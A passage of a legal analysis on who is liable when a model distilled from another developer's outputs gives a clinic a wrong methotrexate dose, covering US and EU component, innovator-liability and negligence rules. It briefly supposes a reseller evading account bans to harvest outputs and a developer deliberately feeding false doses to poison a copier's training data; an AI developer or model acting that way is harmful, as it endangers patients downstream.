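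Birch knows a lot about training language models, so Alder doesn't need to tell it that they make mistakes. But Birch would not know from this that one version of Alder's model confuses drugs taken weekly with drugs taken daily. If Alder had complaints about this on file, it could have told Birch in a single email, and could not have relied on Birch to warn clinics about a fault that Birch had never heard of. The patient's failure-to-warn claim is therefore much stronger if Alder knew of the specific error. In California, Alder would also be liable if it didn't know of the error but could have discovered it using the scientific knowledge available at the time.

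### Whether Alder's answers were defective

Suppose a court accepts Alder's answers as a part, and 40 of the 6,000 dose answers wrongly describe methotrexate for arthritis as a daily drug. The patient can argue that Alder sold a contaminated file. This argument is stronger against Alder than against Birch, because the 40 wrong answers differ from the rest of the file and from what Alder meant to supply, while Birch's customers all get the same model. Alder would reply that some errors are normal in text from a language model, just as some clay is normal in a load of gravel.

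Much would depend on how Alder described the file. If Alder advertised dosing answers checked by pharmacists, 40 dangerous errors would be hard to defend. If it sold unreviewed answers on every subject and told buyers so, a court might well decide that the file matched its description.

The cost of checking the answers supports that distinction. A pharmacist's review of Birch's 6,000 dose answers costs $20,000, and having experts review all 400,000 answers at the same rate would cost Alder about $1.33 million. If each customer needs to check a different 6,000 answers, it is cheaper for the customers to do it until there are about 67 of them:

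$1.33 million / $20,000 ≈ 67

This supports the component-parts doctrine when a supplier sells general-purpose text to a few specialised buyers. The support is weaker if Alder sells the same medical file to a hundred health companies, because one review by Alder would then replace a hundred separate reviews by the buyers.

The patient must also show that the 40 errors caused the overdose. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) calls this difficult when one company supplies data and others train, adapt and deploy the model. It is easier if Birch has kept its training file, because an examiner can then retrain the student on corrected answers. If the retrained student still writes "once a day" in 28% of drafts, down from 30%, the claim based on a defective part probably fails, however careless Alder was.

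### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One US court has applied section 5 to a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether Megan Garcia could sue Google as well as the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intense conversations with the app's chatbots.

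Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of the app. Two Google engineers had developed a language model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release, citing its safety policies. The engineers left in 2021 to found Character Technologies. According to the complaint, the model behind their app was "invented and initially built at Google", and Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design. From 2023, Google's cloud service also provided the specialised chips that ran the model. Google answered that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in the app.

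On May 21, 2025, the court let the component claim against Google proceed, but it said that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had published. The court relied on *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), which rejected the argument that drug companies supply a component to generic manufacturers that copy their labels. By the same reasoning, answers that Alder posts online for anyone to read are not a component, though answers that it sells to Birch might be.

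The court then held that Google's alleged involvement amounted to substantial participation. It contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a company had not substantially participated merely by designing car seats with the carmaker. The weakest part of the ruling is its reliance on the cloud service. Renting chips to a company does not give the supplier a say in what the company builds with them, and under section 5's comments, technical services alone are not enough. The allegation that the model was first built at Google fits the rule much better.

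Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The court let this claim proceed too, because Google's researchers had written about the dangers of its models, and its cloud services were tailored to Character Technologies' needs. A similar claim against Alder would need evidence that Alder knew Birch was selling a defective model, not just that it should have known.

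At this stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's denial that it had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before the component theory reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar lawsuits.

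Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that the ruling could expose developers of foundation models and cloud companies to more lawsuits. It may, but Google had unusually close ties to Character.AI. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character.AI came out of Google, which later licensed its technology and rehired key engineers. A company that only sells text to another is much less involved in the resulting product.

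### Part, raw material, tool or information

Google was accused of supplying a model, but Alder supplied only text, so a court would still have to decide how to classify the text.

The patient would argue that the answers are a part of the student, since Birch bought them to put into its model and an examiner can measure what they changed. Alder would reply that the finished student consists of 70 billion weights and contains none of the answers, except perhaps a few it has memorised. But a part doesn't have to stay recognisable. A baker's supplier can be liable for contaminated flour even though nobody can pick the flour out of the loaf.

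Raw material is the closest physical comparison, because Alder's answers have many possible uses and Birch processes them into something quite different. The comparison mostly favours Alder, which would be liable for contamination but not for Birch's decision to use general-purpose text in a medical product.

If Alder's model only scored answers that Birch's own model had written, it was more like a tool than a part, much as the press that stamps an oven's door is not part of the oven. Section 5 would be a poor fit because it covers parts that end up in a product, and the student doesn't contain the scores. The patient would have to argue instead that Alder's scoring service was itself a defective product, or that Alder ran it carelessly. But a bad score can change the student's weights just as a bad answer can, so it seems arbitrary for liability to depend on which of them Alder sold.

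Alder's best argument is that it sold information. As the Florida court noted in *Garcia*, US courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. They have refused to apply strict liability to the text of *Dungeons & Dragons* and to the ideas in video games. The court allowed Garcia's product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than ideas or expressions within it. A claim that an answer gave the wrong dose concerns the answer's words. Google made the related argument in another suicide case in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

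The patient could answer that Birch bought the text to train a model, not to read it. The reader of a medical handbook can notice that a dose looks wrong and check it elsewhere, but a training script adjusts the model's weights to fit whatever is in the file. Text sold for training works more like an ingredient than a book. This is a good argument, though a court would have to go beyond existing cases to accept it.

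If Alder wins this point, the patient can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. The component-parts doctrine would give Alder some protection there too, because in California it applies to negligence claims as well as strict liability. If a court refused to treat the answers as a part, Alder could argue that it had no reason to supervise Birch's design.

### The EU rules on components

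The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that goes into a product or connects to it, including raw materials and some digital services. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The component must have been integrated within the product manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer integrated it or consented to its integration. Birch itself trained the student, so the patient would easily meet this condition. The Directive does not require Alder to have had any control over the training.

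Recital 13, part of the Directive's explanatory introduction, excludes information from the meaning of "product", and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. This may exclude the 400,000 exchanges, even though the words "intangible" and "raw materials" seem to cover them. The Directive also defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so Alder could argue that a company that sells only information is not a manufacturer.

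The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the old rules in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, much the same kind of mistake as writing "day" for "week", and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

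The patient's best reply is to compare Birch's training file to a digital manufacturing file, relying on another recital. The European Union treats digital manufacturing files as products, so a person injured by a 3D-printed object can sue over a defect in the design file. A program likewise uses Birch's training file to make something. But the definition covers only files for making tangible items, and a language model isn't tangible.

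Alder might be supplying a component if it instead provided a continuing service, such as a model that Birch's student consulted before writing each dose. The Directive's examples of components include the live traffic data in a navigation system, because the system can't perform one of its functions without it. Released weights would be easier to classify than a continuing service or a one-off sale of text, because the Directive expressly says that software can be a component. If Alder sells text once, the student then works without Alder, and the exclusion of information probably defeats the strict liability claim, although the patient could still sue for negligence under national law.

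If a court treated the answers as a component, Alder would have a further defence. The maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. For example, Birch might have sent Alder's model a list of drugs and asked for the daily dose of each. If the model gave a daily dose for methotrexate because of that wording, Alder could blame Birch's instructions. Alder could not rely on a licence in which Birch agreed to bear all liability, because the Directive does not let contracts limit an injured person's claim.

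### Two versions of the sale

The difference between selling a part and helping to design the product is clearest when nothing is wrong with the part. Suppose all 6,000 of Alder's dose answers are correct, and 60 of them describe cancer treatments in which patients take methotrexate daily for several days. Before training, an engineer shortens the examples by removing the disease names. The student learns from these 60 examples that people take methotrexate once a day, and this schedule appears in 30% of its drafts for the clinic's request. When an examiner restores the names and retrains the student, the rate falls to 1%.

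In the first version, Alder sold Birch the file as general-purpose text, and one of Birch's engineers removed the names. Section 5 protects Alder because its answers were sound and it took no part in the integration. Alder also had no duty to warn. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb*, the seller of a component doesn't have to warn a sophisticated buyer about dangers that arise only because the component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. In Europe, Alder could attribute the defect to the student's design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls the failed layer liable. Birch controlled the training, so this approach would lead to the same result. Holding Alder liable in this version would require it to foresee every way a customer might edit correct answers.

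In the second version, Alder also sold Birch three months of work by two of its engineers. The engineers knew that the student was for clinics, chose the dose questions with Birch and wrote the script that removed the names. If a court accepts the answers as a part, Alder has substantially participated in fitting them into the student's design. The script made the student defective, and the retraining test connects that defect to the overdose. Alder would be liable even though every answer it sold was correct, and Birch would remain liable too. Alder would probably not be liable if the engineers had only explained how to download the file, because that is technical advice. The case would be harder if Birch had written the script and Alder's engineers had reviewed and approved it. A court would probably look at how much Birch relied on their approval.

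The EU Directive has no separate rule for suppliers that help to design the product. Its defence for component makers refers to the design of the product without saying who must have designed it. In the second version, a literal reading would let Alder escape liability by blaming a script that its own engineers wrote. The patient could respond that Alder is a manufacturer of the student because it helped to develop it, and the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops" a product. That is the more sensible reading, but a court might doubt that lending Birch two engineers for three months made Alder a developer of the student. If it did, the patient would have to show under national law that the engineers were negligent, which may not be difficult if they removed the diseases from medical questions without testing the result.

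## Claims against the teacher's developer when its outputs were copied without permission

Suppose instead that Alder never agreed to deal with Birch. Birch bought its exchanges from the reseller who kept opening new false accounts as Alder closed the old ones, and the file again contains the 40 wrong answers about methotrexate. The component-parts doctrine fits poorly here because Alder did not choose to supply a maker of medical software and was trying to keep such buyers out.

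The patient could also invoke innovator liability, which makes the maker of an original product liable for harm done by another company's copy, or argue that Alder was careless in letting anyone collect so many of its answers. No court is reported to have applied either theory to a language model. The closest precedents for innovator liability concern generic drugs.

### Why patients sued the original drug makers

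A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, usually sold once the patent has expired. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 federal statute, its maker can get it approved without repeating the original clinical trials by showing that the copy is equivalent and carries the same label, including the warnings. The brand-name maker can strengthen a warning without waiting for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the generic maker can change its label only to match the brand's or to follow the FDA's instructions.

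Doctors prescribed Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy the brand-name digestive drug Reglan, but their pharmacists supplied the generic version, metoclopramide. After taking it for several years, both women developed a severe movement disorder and sued the generic makers for inadequate warnings. The US Supreme Court rejected their claims in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (Thomas, 2011). State law required a stronger warning, but federal law forbade the generic makers to add one, and federal law prevailed. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had allowed similar claims against brand-name makers. A patient's right to compensation could therefore depend on which version the pharmacist supplied.

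Some patients had sued the original makers before 2011, but patients had a much stronger reason to do so after *PLIVA*, because the company that wrote a generic drug's warning was often the only one left to sue if that warning was inadequate.

### Courts that accepted innovator liability

A California appeals court was the first to accept such a claim, in *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008). It reasoned that doctors foreseeably rely on the brand-name maker's information even when the pharmacist supplies a generic. The Supreme Court of California confirmed the rule in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). A pregnant woman had taken generic terbutaline in 2007 to hold off premature labour, and doctors later diagnosed her twins with autism. The family alleged that the drug had damaged the twins' brains before birth, and that Novartis, which used to sell the brand-name version, should have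 warned of the risk. The court assumed the allegations were true because it had to decide only whether Novartis owed the twins a duty of care.

In California everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy, which the court did not find here. Novartis knew "to a legal certainty" that any gap in its label would reappear on the generic one. Generics also make up about 94% of prescriptions for drugs that have a generic version, so a brand-name maker liable only to its own customers would have little reason to keep the label up to date. The duty would add no burden, because federal law already required Novartis to maintain the label. Federal law gives brand-name makers years of monopoly in return for that responsibility.

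Novartis had sold its rights in the drug six years before the pregnancy. The court held that the sale did not automatically end the company's liability for faults already in the label. By analogy, Alder couldn't avoid liability just because it had since withdrawn the version of its model that Birch copied.

Massachusetts accepted a narrower form of liability. Brian Rafferty took generic finasteride for an enlarged prostate and suffered sexual side effects that persisted after he stopped. The label, copied from Merck's, stated that these effects would go away. Rafferty alleged that Merck had been warning patients in several other countries since 2008 that they could persist. In *Rafferty v. Merck & Co., Inc* (Gants, 2018), the state's highest court held that users of a generic can sue the brand-name maker only if it recklessly disregarded an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury.

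The court worried that liability for ordinary carelessness would discourage the development of new drugs. If a company sells 10% of the packets but pays for all the injuries, the price of each packet it sells has to cover the injuries from ten. But the court would not excuse recklessness, since even a trespasser has a right not to be recklessly harmed.

### Courts that rejected it

Most courts have refused to hold a brand-name drug's maker liable for harm caused by a generic copy. The leading case is *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), about a six-week-old baby who died after taking generic promethazine. A federal appeals court held that Maryland law allows claims over a product only against the company that made it. It also assumed that generic makers could strengthen their own warnings, which *PLIVA* later showed to be wrong. The Supreme Court of California noted that the FDA took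 six more years to advise against giving the drug to children under two, and blamed *Foster* for weakening the brand-name maker's incentive to warn.

In *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia acknowledged the mistake in *Foster* but reached the same result. Kimmy McNair had developed acute respiratory distress after taking a generic antibiotic, and the brand-name maker controlled the wording of the label. The majority held that the product was the drug, not the label, and that another company had made the drug. It accepted the argument that such injuries result from generic-drug laws, which brand-name makers don't control.

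The majority also quoted *Huck v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Iowa's highest court asked where this kind of liability would stop. If a competitor copied a leading company's popular car seat design, the Iowa court asked, could someone hurt in the copy sue the leading company? Workman (2018), in a dissent in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* that one other justice joined, treated the case as a fairly ordinary one about negligence and failure to warn.

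Alabama's highest court accepted innovator liability in *Wyeth v. Weeks* (2014), but the state's legislature soon overrode the decision by statute. The statute requires a claimant to prove that the defendant designed, made, sold or leased the particular product that caused the injury, not just a similar one. It isn't limited to drugs, so the patient would have great difficulty using *Weeks* against Alder.

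### Copying by law and copying by choice

These decisions conflict on drugs but largely agree on products that companies copy by choice. Nearly all the differences between a generic drug and Birch's student favour Alder.

| Point of comparison | Generic drug | Birch's student model |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for copying | Federal law requires the same label | Birch chose to copy, against Alder's wishes |
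| Who can correct the fault | Mainly the original maker | Birch can filter, retrain or add a dose check |
| Other defendants | Often none for a bad warning | Birch and the clinic |
| Benefit to the original maker | Years of monopoly | Perhaps some account fees |
| Closeness of the copy | Equivalent drug, identical label | Different weights, imperfect imitation |
| What the original maker knows | Generics will repeat its label | It may never have heard of Birch |

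Compulsion is the most important of these. In *T.H.*, Justice Carol Corrigan accepted liability for generic drugs "only because" federal law requires their labels to match the brand's. The majority was less strict, but said courts might have to reconsider the rule if the FDA let generic makers write their own warnings. Birch has always been free to write its own warnings. The majority also left in place *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which held that makers of valves and pumps did not have to warn about asbestos in replacement parts made by other companies.

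The closest case on voluntary copying, *Firestone Steel Products Co. v. Barajas* (Baker, 1996), is about truck wheels. Firestone had patented a tapered wheel and let the whole industry use the design for free. Kelsey-Hayes made a narrower version. Jimmy Barajas apparently tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on one of its 16.5-inch wheels, and the tyre exploded and killed him. Baker held for the Texas Supreme Court that Firestone owed Barajas no duty, not even a duty to warn. He wrote that otherwise the first carmaker to develop airbags could be liable for every other company's airbags.

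Alder is in a better position than Firestone, which had invited others to copy its design. The patient could reply that Kelsey-Hayes had changed the wheel substantially, whereas Birch trained on Alder's answers word for word. There is some support for the patient in a separate opinion in *Firestone Steel Products Co. v. Barajas*, under which even a designer who doesn't make the product should take ordinary care over the design. But according to the same opinion, the family would have had trouble proving carelessness and causation. The patient would have the same trouble, although retraining the student on corrected answers could make causation easier to prove.

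If Birch is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, the patient may argue that Alder is the only party able to pay. The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* describes innovator liability as "liability-by-necessity" for similar reasons. The patient's argument is unlikely to succeed. The West Virginia court rejected it even though federal law had left Kimmy McNair with no claim against the generic maker, whereas the law does allow the patient a claim against Birch.

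### False information that reaches a third person

The patient might do better to base the claim on what Alder's model wrote. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical injury to a third person, but only if the recipient reasonably relied on the information and the giver should have expected it to put others in danger.

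The injured person doesn't need to have seen the information. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), California's highest court held that a school district could be liable for a misleading letter recommending a former employee, who then molested a student at another school. The patient could compare Alder's wrong answers to that letter. Unlike innovator liability, this claim doesn't require the student model to be a copy of Alder's product. An overdose is also the kind of injury that wrong dosing information tends to cause.

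Reliance is the claim's main weakness. Birch fed 400,000 answers into a training script without reading them, and a court may doubt that this was reasonable, especially if Alder's terms forbade the use and told customers to check medical answers. State law also varies. Minnesota courts, for example, have limited the claim to financial losses. Iowa allows it only against people in the business of supplying information for others' guidance, which might describe Alder.

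### Failing to stop the harvesting

The patient also argues that Alder should have protected its outputs better. Courts have considered similar claims against people who left cars or guns where others could misuse them.

In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a thief took an unlocked car with the key inside and injured a motorcyclist. California's highest court held that the owner owed the motorcyclist no duty to keep the car from a careless thief. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court allowed liability when someone left a two-ton truck unlocked overnight in a rough neighbourhood with the key inside. A thief was more likely to take the truck and could do more damage with it. For guns, Gants cites *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), where the court held that a homeowner must take reasonable care to secure firearms stored in the house. The homeowner owed that duty to a police officer who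 was shot by someone with unsupervised access to the house.

These cases suggest that the duty grows with the danger of an item and the chance that the wrong person will get it. They fit a wrong dose poorly. A gun owner can lock up a gun without putting anyone at risk, but Alder sells its answers to the public, and any customer could have received the same advice about methotrexate.

Another difficulty is that a careless person is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody, so the rule doesn't cover a toe broken when the child drops the gun. Weak account checks are dangerous mainly because someone could build a capable model without Alder's safeguards, but a patient who received a daily dose of a weekly drug was harmed by a bad answer rather than a missing safeguard.

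The theory fits better if Birch's student helps an extortionist write malware that shuts down the clinic's computers, and Alder's own model would have refused. The missing safeguards then cause the harm. The clinic would still have to show that the extortionist couldn't have carried out the attack without Birch's model. Sokhansanj asks whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether open-weight models that anyone can already download give the same help. If those models do, stopping Birch might not have stopped the attack.

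#### What reasonable protection would achieve

Alder can't block everyone who collects training data. Sokhansanj notes that distillers use ordinary channels such as subscriptions and API keys, and an account used to ask a few hundred questions may look like any other customer's. (Whether Birch's access was unlawful matters more to Alder's claims against Birch.) Sokhansanj recommends that developers look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, close the accounts involved and share information about proxy networks. A developer would look careless if it ignored a rival's specific warning about the reseller, but might not if it closed hundreds of accounts and lost track of the rest.

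The patient must also show that better protection would have prevented the overdose. Suppose reasonable care required defences like Anthropic's, which appear to have cut harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, and those defences would have blocked Birch's exchanges at random.

| Share blocked | Exchanges left | Wrong methotrexate answers left, on average | Chance that none of the 40 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
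| 90% | 40,000 | 4 | 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5% |
| 99% | 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% |

If 99% had been blocked, the patient could argue that the wrong answers would probably never have reached Birch. If 90% had been blocked, about four wrong answers would have got through, and an examiner could train student models on random tenths of the file to see whether four are enough to teach the error. Alder could also argue that Birch would have kept collecting for longer, or bought answers containing the same mistake from one of Alder's rivals.

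### When another person's wrongdoing breaks the causal chain

Before the patient was hurt, the reseller used false names, Birch sold a medical model without adequate testing, and the nurse approved a draft without checking it. Alder would argue that one of these was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so independent of Alder's conduct that Alder is no longer legally responsible.

Someone else's carelessness usually doesn't break the chain of causation. In *T.H.*, Novartis argued that the company that had bought the drug should have corrected the label. The Supreme Court of California answered that a defendant can't excuse its own negligence merely because another company should have corrected the mistake. People may normally assume that others will do their duty, but not once they have reason to know otherwise. By this reasoning, the nurse's oversight and Birch's failure to test probably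 don't break the chain in California, though both may reduce Alder's share of the loss.

Deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation more often. The main exception is when the defendant was careless precisely because its conduct created a risk of that wrongdoing. A gun owner who leaves a cabinet unlocked can't call the theft a superseding cause, because the lock is meant to prevent theft. Similarly, if Alder carelessly let resellers collect its outputs, the reseller's use of false names doesn't excuse Alder.

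Birch's later conduct could still do so. Suppose Birch's own tests showed the student writing "once a day" in 30% of drafts, and Birch hid the results to win the clinic's business. Even if Alder should have expected some companies to copy its answers carelessly, it had much less reason to expect one to sell a model it knew would overdose patients. A court could well treat Birch's decision to sell the model anyway as a superseding cause.

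### Whether public warnings make later harm foreseeable

Teacher developers have warned that copying is dangerous. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote about safeguards being lost through copying. If Alder had published a similar warning, the patient's lawyers would use it as evidence that Alder foresaw the harm.

Such a warning would help in the malware case, where the missing safeguards caused the damage, but it is weaker evidence that Alder foresaw a wrong dose. A court would also need more than foreseeability to impose a duty. In *T.H.*, Corrigan quoted an earlier judge's remark that on a clear day "a court can foresee forever", and even the majority also weighed costs and benefits. The courts in Iowa and West Virginia give foreseeability less weight than California's courts do.

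Alder's best reply is that liability would punish it for being open. Ramakrishnan's concern about internal tests applies to publications too. A lawyer might advise Alder not to publish its research on copied models, or not to do it at all. US evidence rules generally stop claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but this protection wouldn't cover a warning Alder published before the overdose.

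The argument is less persuasive for widely known risks. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known, and after the security agencies' joint advisory of September 2026 no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of unauthorised distillation, so Alder would gain little by keeping quiet about it. The argument is much stronger for private findings. Suppose Alder ran an unpublished experiment showing that students often copy its dosing errors. The patient's lawyers could use that evidence, which would not exist if Alder had not run the experiment.

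Courts could reduce the problem by treating disclosure as part of reasonable care. In *T.H.*, the court left Novartis free to argue at trial that it had told the drug's buyer about the risks, and that this broke the causal link between its label and the injury. Alder could likewise argue that a clear public notice about methotrexate shifted responsibility to Birch.

### The EU defence of not placing the product on the market

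In the European Union, Alder would have a defence under the revised Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer escapes strict liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the Union, whether for payment or free of charge.

Birch, not Alder, placed the student on the market, but Alder hardly needs that defence because it did not make the student either. The patient would have to argue that Alder made a defective component, the answers, and that Birch integrated it into the student. Alder would first reply that the answers are information and not a product, which may well end the claim. If that failed, Alder would have to prove that it never placed the answers on the market.

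The EU Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the 1985 rules narrowly in *Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001). A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with defective fluid made at another hospital run by the same county. The county argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid had not left its control. The court disagreed, saying the defence mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer has caused the product to leave the production process.

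That describes a theft of unreleased weights very well. If a thief copied a model that Alder was still testing and sold it to Birch, Alder should be able to rely on the defence. The defence is harder to apply to harvested answers, because Alder was already offering answers from the same model to paying customers. Alder meant to supply whoever held the accounts, which weakens any objection that it never meant to supply Birch. The defence would be stronger if Alder had kept the model out of Europe and the reseller had opened all the accounts in the United States, because Alder could then show that it had never supplied those answers in the Union.

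The defence wouldn't prevent a negligence claim under national law.

### Whether Alder must warn those who copied it

Suppose Alder discovers the methotrexate error in March, three months before the overdose, and corrects its own model. The student still has the error, and a warning to Birch could have prevented the injury.

US law sometimes requires a seller to warn about dangers it discovers after a sale. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the duty arises when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

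- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them.

A fatal dosing error easily meets the first and last conditions. The other two depend on how Birch got the exchanges. If Birch had opened an account in its own name, Alder could email it a warning. With the reseller's false accounts, Alder has only invented names, and if Birch had downloaded the answers in a free dataset, Alder would have no names at all. Section 10 also concerns the seller's own products, and *Barajas* counts against a duty to warn about another company's product.

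A duty to warn Birch individually is therefore unlikely unless Alder knows that Birch copied it. The case for requiring a public notice is stronger. Alder may already have to warn its own customers, who could have acted on the same wrong answers, and posting that warning publicly costs almost nothing more. The Supreme Court of California used similar reasoning when it found that a duty to users of generic drugs would add nothing to the brand-name maker's burden. If the notice gave the affected versions and dates, Birch could use its own records to find the 40 answers.

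Publishing a fault is not always wise. Details of a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards could help attackers before other developers have fixed the problem. Courts also worry that people ignore warnings when there are too many. Neither is a strong objection to a short notice about a potentially fatal drug error.

Alder's silence is hardest to defend if the company knows that clinics are using a copied model. Suppose its investigators trace the reseller's accounts to Birch in April, and Alder's managers decide to say nothing because a scandal would hurt a competitor. The patient could then invoke the recklessness standard from Gants, but a court would have to extend it beyond drug labels. The patient would also still face the rule that nobody has to warn about another company's product.

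Alder would be in a much worse position if it had detected the reseller's accounts and, instead of closing them, deliberately supplied false doses to spoil Birch's training data. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse had to compensate a trespasser shot by a spring gun they had set, even though he had gone there to steal, whereas the patient in Alder's case had done nothing wrong.

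## Dividing the loss between the developers

Suppose the patient wins against all three defendants, and the jury puts 70% of the responsibility on Birch, 20% on Alder and 10% on the clinic. On a loss of $1 million, those shares come to $700,000, $200,000 and $100,000. State or national law determines whether each defendant pays only its own share, and the results differ most when one defendant can't pay.

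The jury bases these percentages on both causation and how careless each defendant was. An examiner may find that 80% of the student's dosing errors disappear without Alder's answers, but that doesn't make Alder 80% responsible, because Birch could have caught the errors wherever they came from.

### The rules in US states

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from any one of the three. Alder is the likely target because it is the richest. It can then claim $700,000 from Birch and $100,000 from the clinic as contribution, which is repayment of what it paid beyond its own share. Most states divide the loss by fault in this way, but Massachusetts divides it equally, so each defendant would bear about $333,000 there, even the clinic, which was 10% at fault.

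Under several-only liability, which Florida generally uses, each defendant owes only its own share, and the patient has to collect from all three.

Many states combine the two. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible, so the patient could collect $1 million from Birch but only $200,000 from Alder. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss is economic, Alder might have to pay all of that plus 20% of the other $400,000, or $680,000 in total.

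As long as everyone can pay, the choice of rule mostly affects who has to collect the money. The patient gets $1 million and, outside states like Massachusetts, the final split is 70–20–10.

### When Birch can't pay

Now suppose that claims by other patients have bankrupted Birch and nothing is left for this one. Somebody has to bear Birch's $700,000.

| Rule | Alder bears | Clinic bears | Patient bears |
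|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several: Alder pays first and keeps Birch's share | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several: Alder and the clinic divide Birch's share | $667,000 | $333,000 | $0 |
| California | $480,000 | $240,000 | $280,000 |
| Texas or Florida | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

The second row follows the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law that divides an uncollectible share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, here two to one. The California row divides Birch's part of the economic loss the same way.

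The argument for joint liability is that the patient did nothing wrong, but a company with 20% of the responsibility can end up paying 90% of the damages. That objection is weaker if Alder sold Birch the answers, because Alder could have asked for proof of insurance first, and stronger if a reseller collected the answers through false accounts.

California's division may not apply to strict liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), which concerned a failed bicycle fork, a California appeals court held that companies that supply a single defective product remain jointly liable for the whole injury. If a court treated Alder's answers as a defective part of the student, Alder might owe the full $1 million.

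Several-only liability also gives the patient a reason to sue Alder on a weak claim. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), the Supreme Court of Florida allowed juries to assign fault to people who are not defendants. If the patient sues only Birch and the clinic, and Birch persuades the jury that Alder was 20% responsible, the patient loses $200,000. In a state with full joint and several liability, the patient could sue Birch alone.

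Settlements have a similar effect. Suppose Birch's insurer settles for $100,000 in a state with joint and several liability. Some states subtract the payment from the loss, so Alder and the clinic still owe $900,000. Others subtract Birch's share of the loss, based on its fault, so Alder and the clinic owe only $300,000 and the patient has given up $600,000 by settling.

Birch might instead be solvent but abroad. A US court usually has jurisdiction over a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business in the state. Even then, a judgment is worth little if Birch has no American assets and its home courts won't enforce it. *License to Distill*, by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest labs, calls Anthropic's potential claims against Chinese labs "a right without a remedy" for this reason. The patient would face the same obstacle, but might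 be able to sue an American company that resold the student. Texas, for example, normally protects a seller that didn't make the product, but not when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

### The EU rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company that has compensated the patient can then seek recourse against the others under national law, a process much like contribution.

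The clinic only used the student, so it would normally be liable under national negligence law and not under the Directive. The Directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's conduct contributed to the harm, so Birch owes the patient the full $1 million despite the nurse's mistake. Birch then has to pursue the clinic for the clinic's $100,000 share.

If Alder's answers count as a component and made the student model defective, the patient can collect the full $1 million from Alder when Birch is bankrupt. If they are only information, the patient has to prove negligence by Alder or the clinic. Germany's civil code makes each joint wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, so even the clinic could owe $1 million there. The Directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

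A company that builds a small enterprise's software component into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse against that enterprise. A company able to train a model on the scale of Alder's is unlikely to qualify as a small enterprise.

#### When the manufacturer is outside the Union

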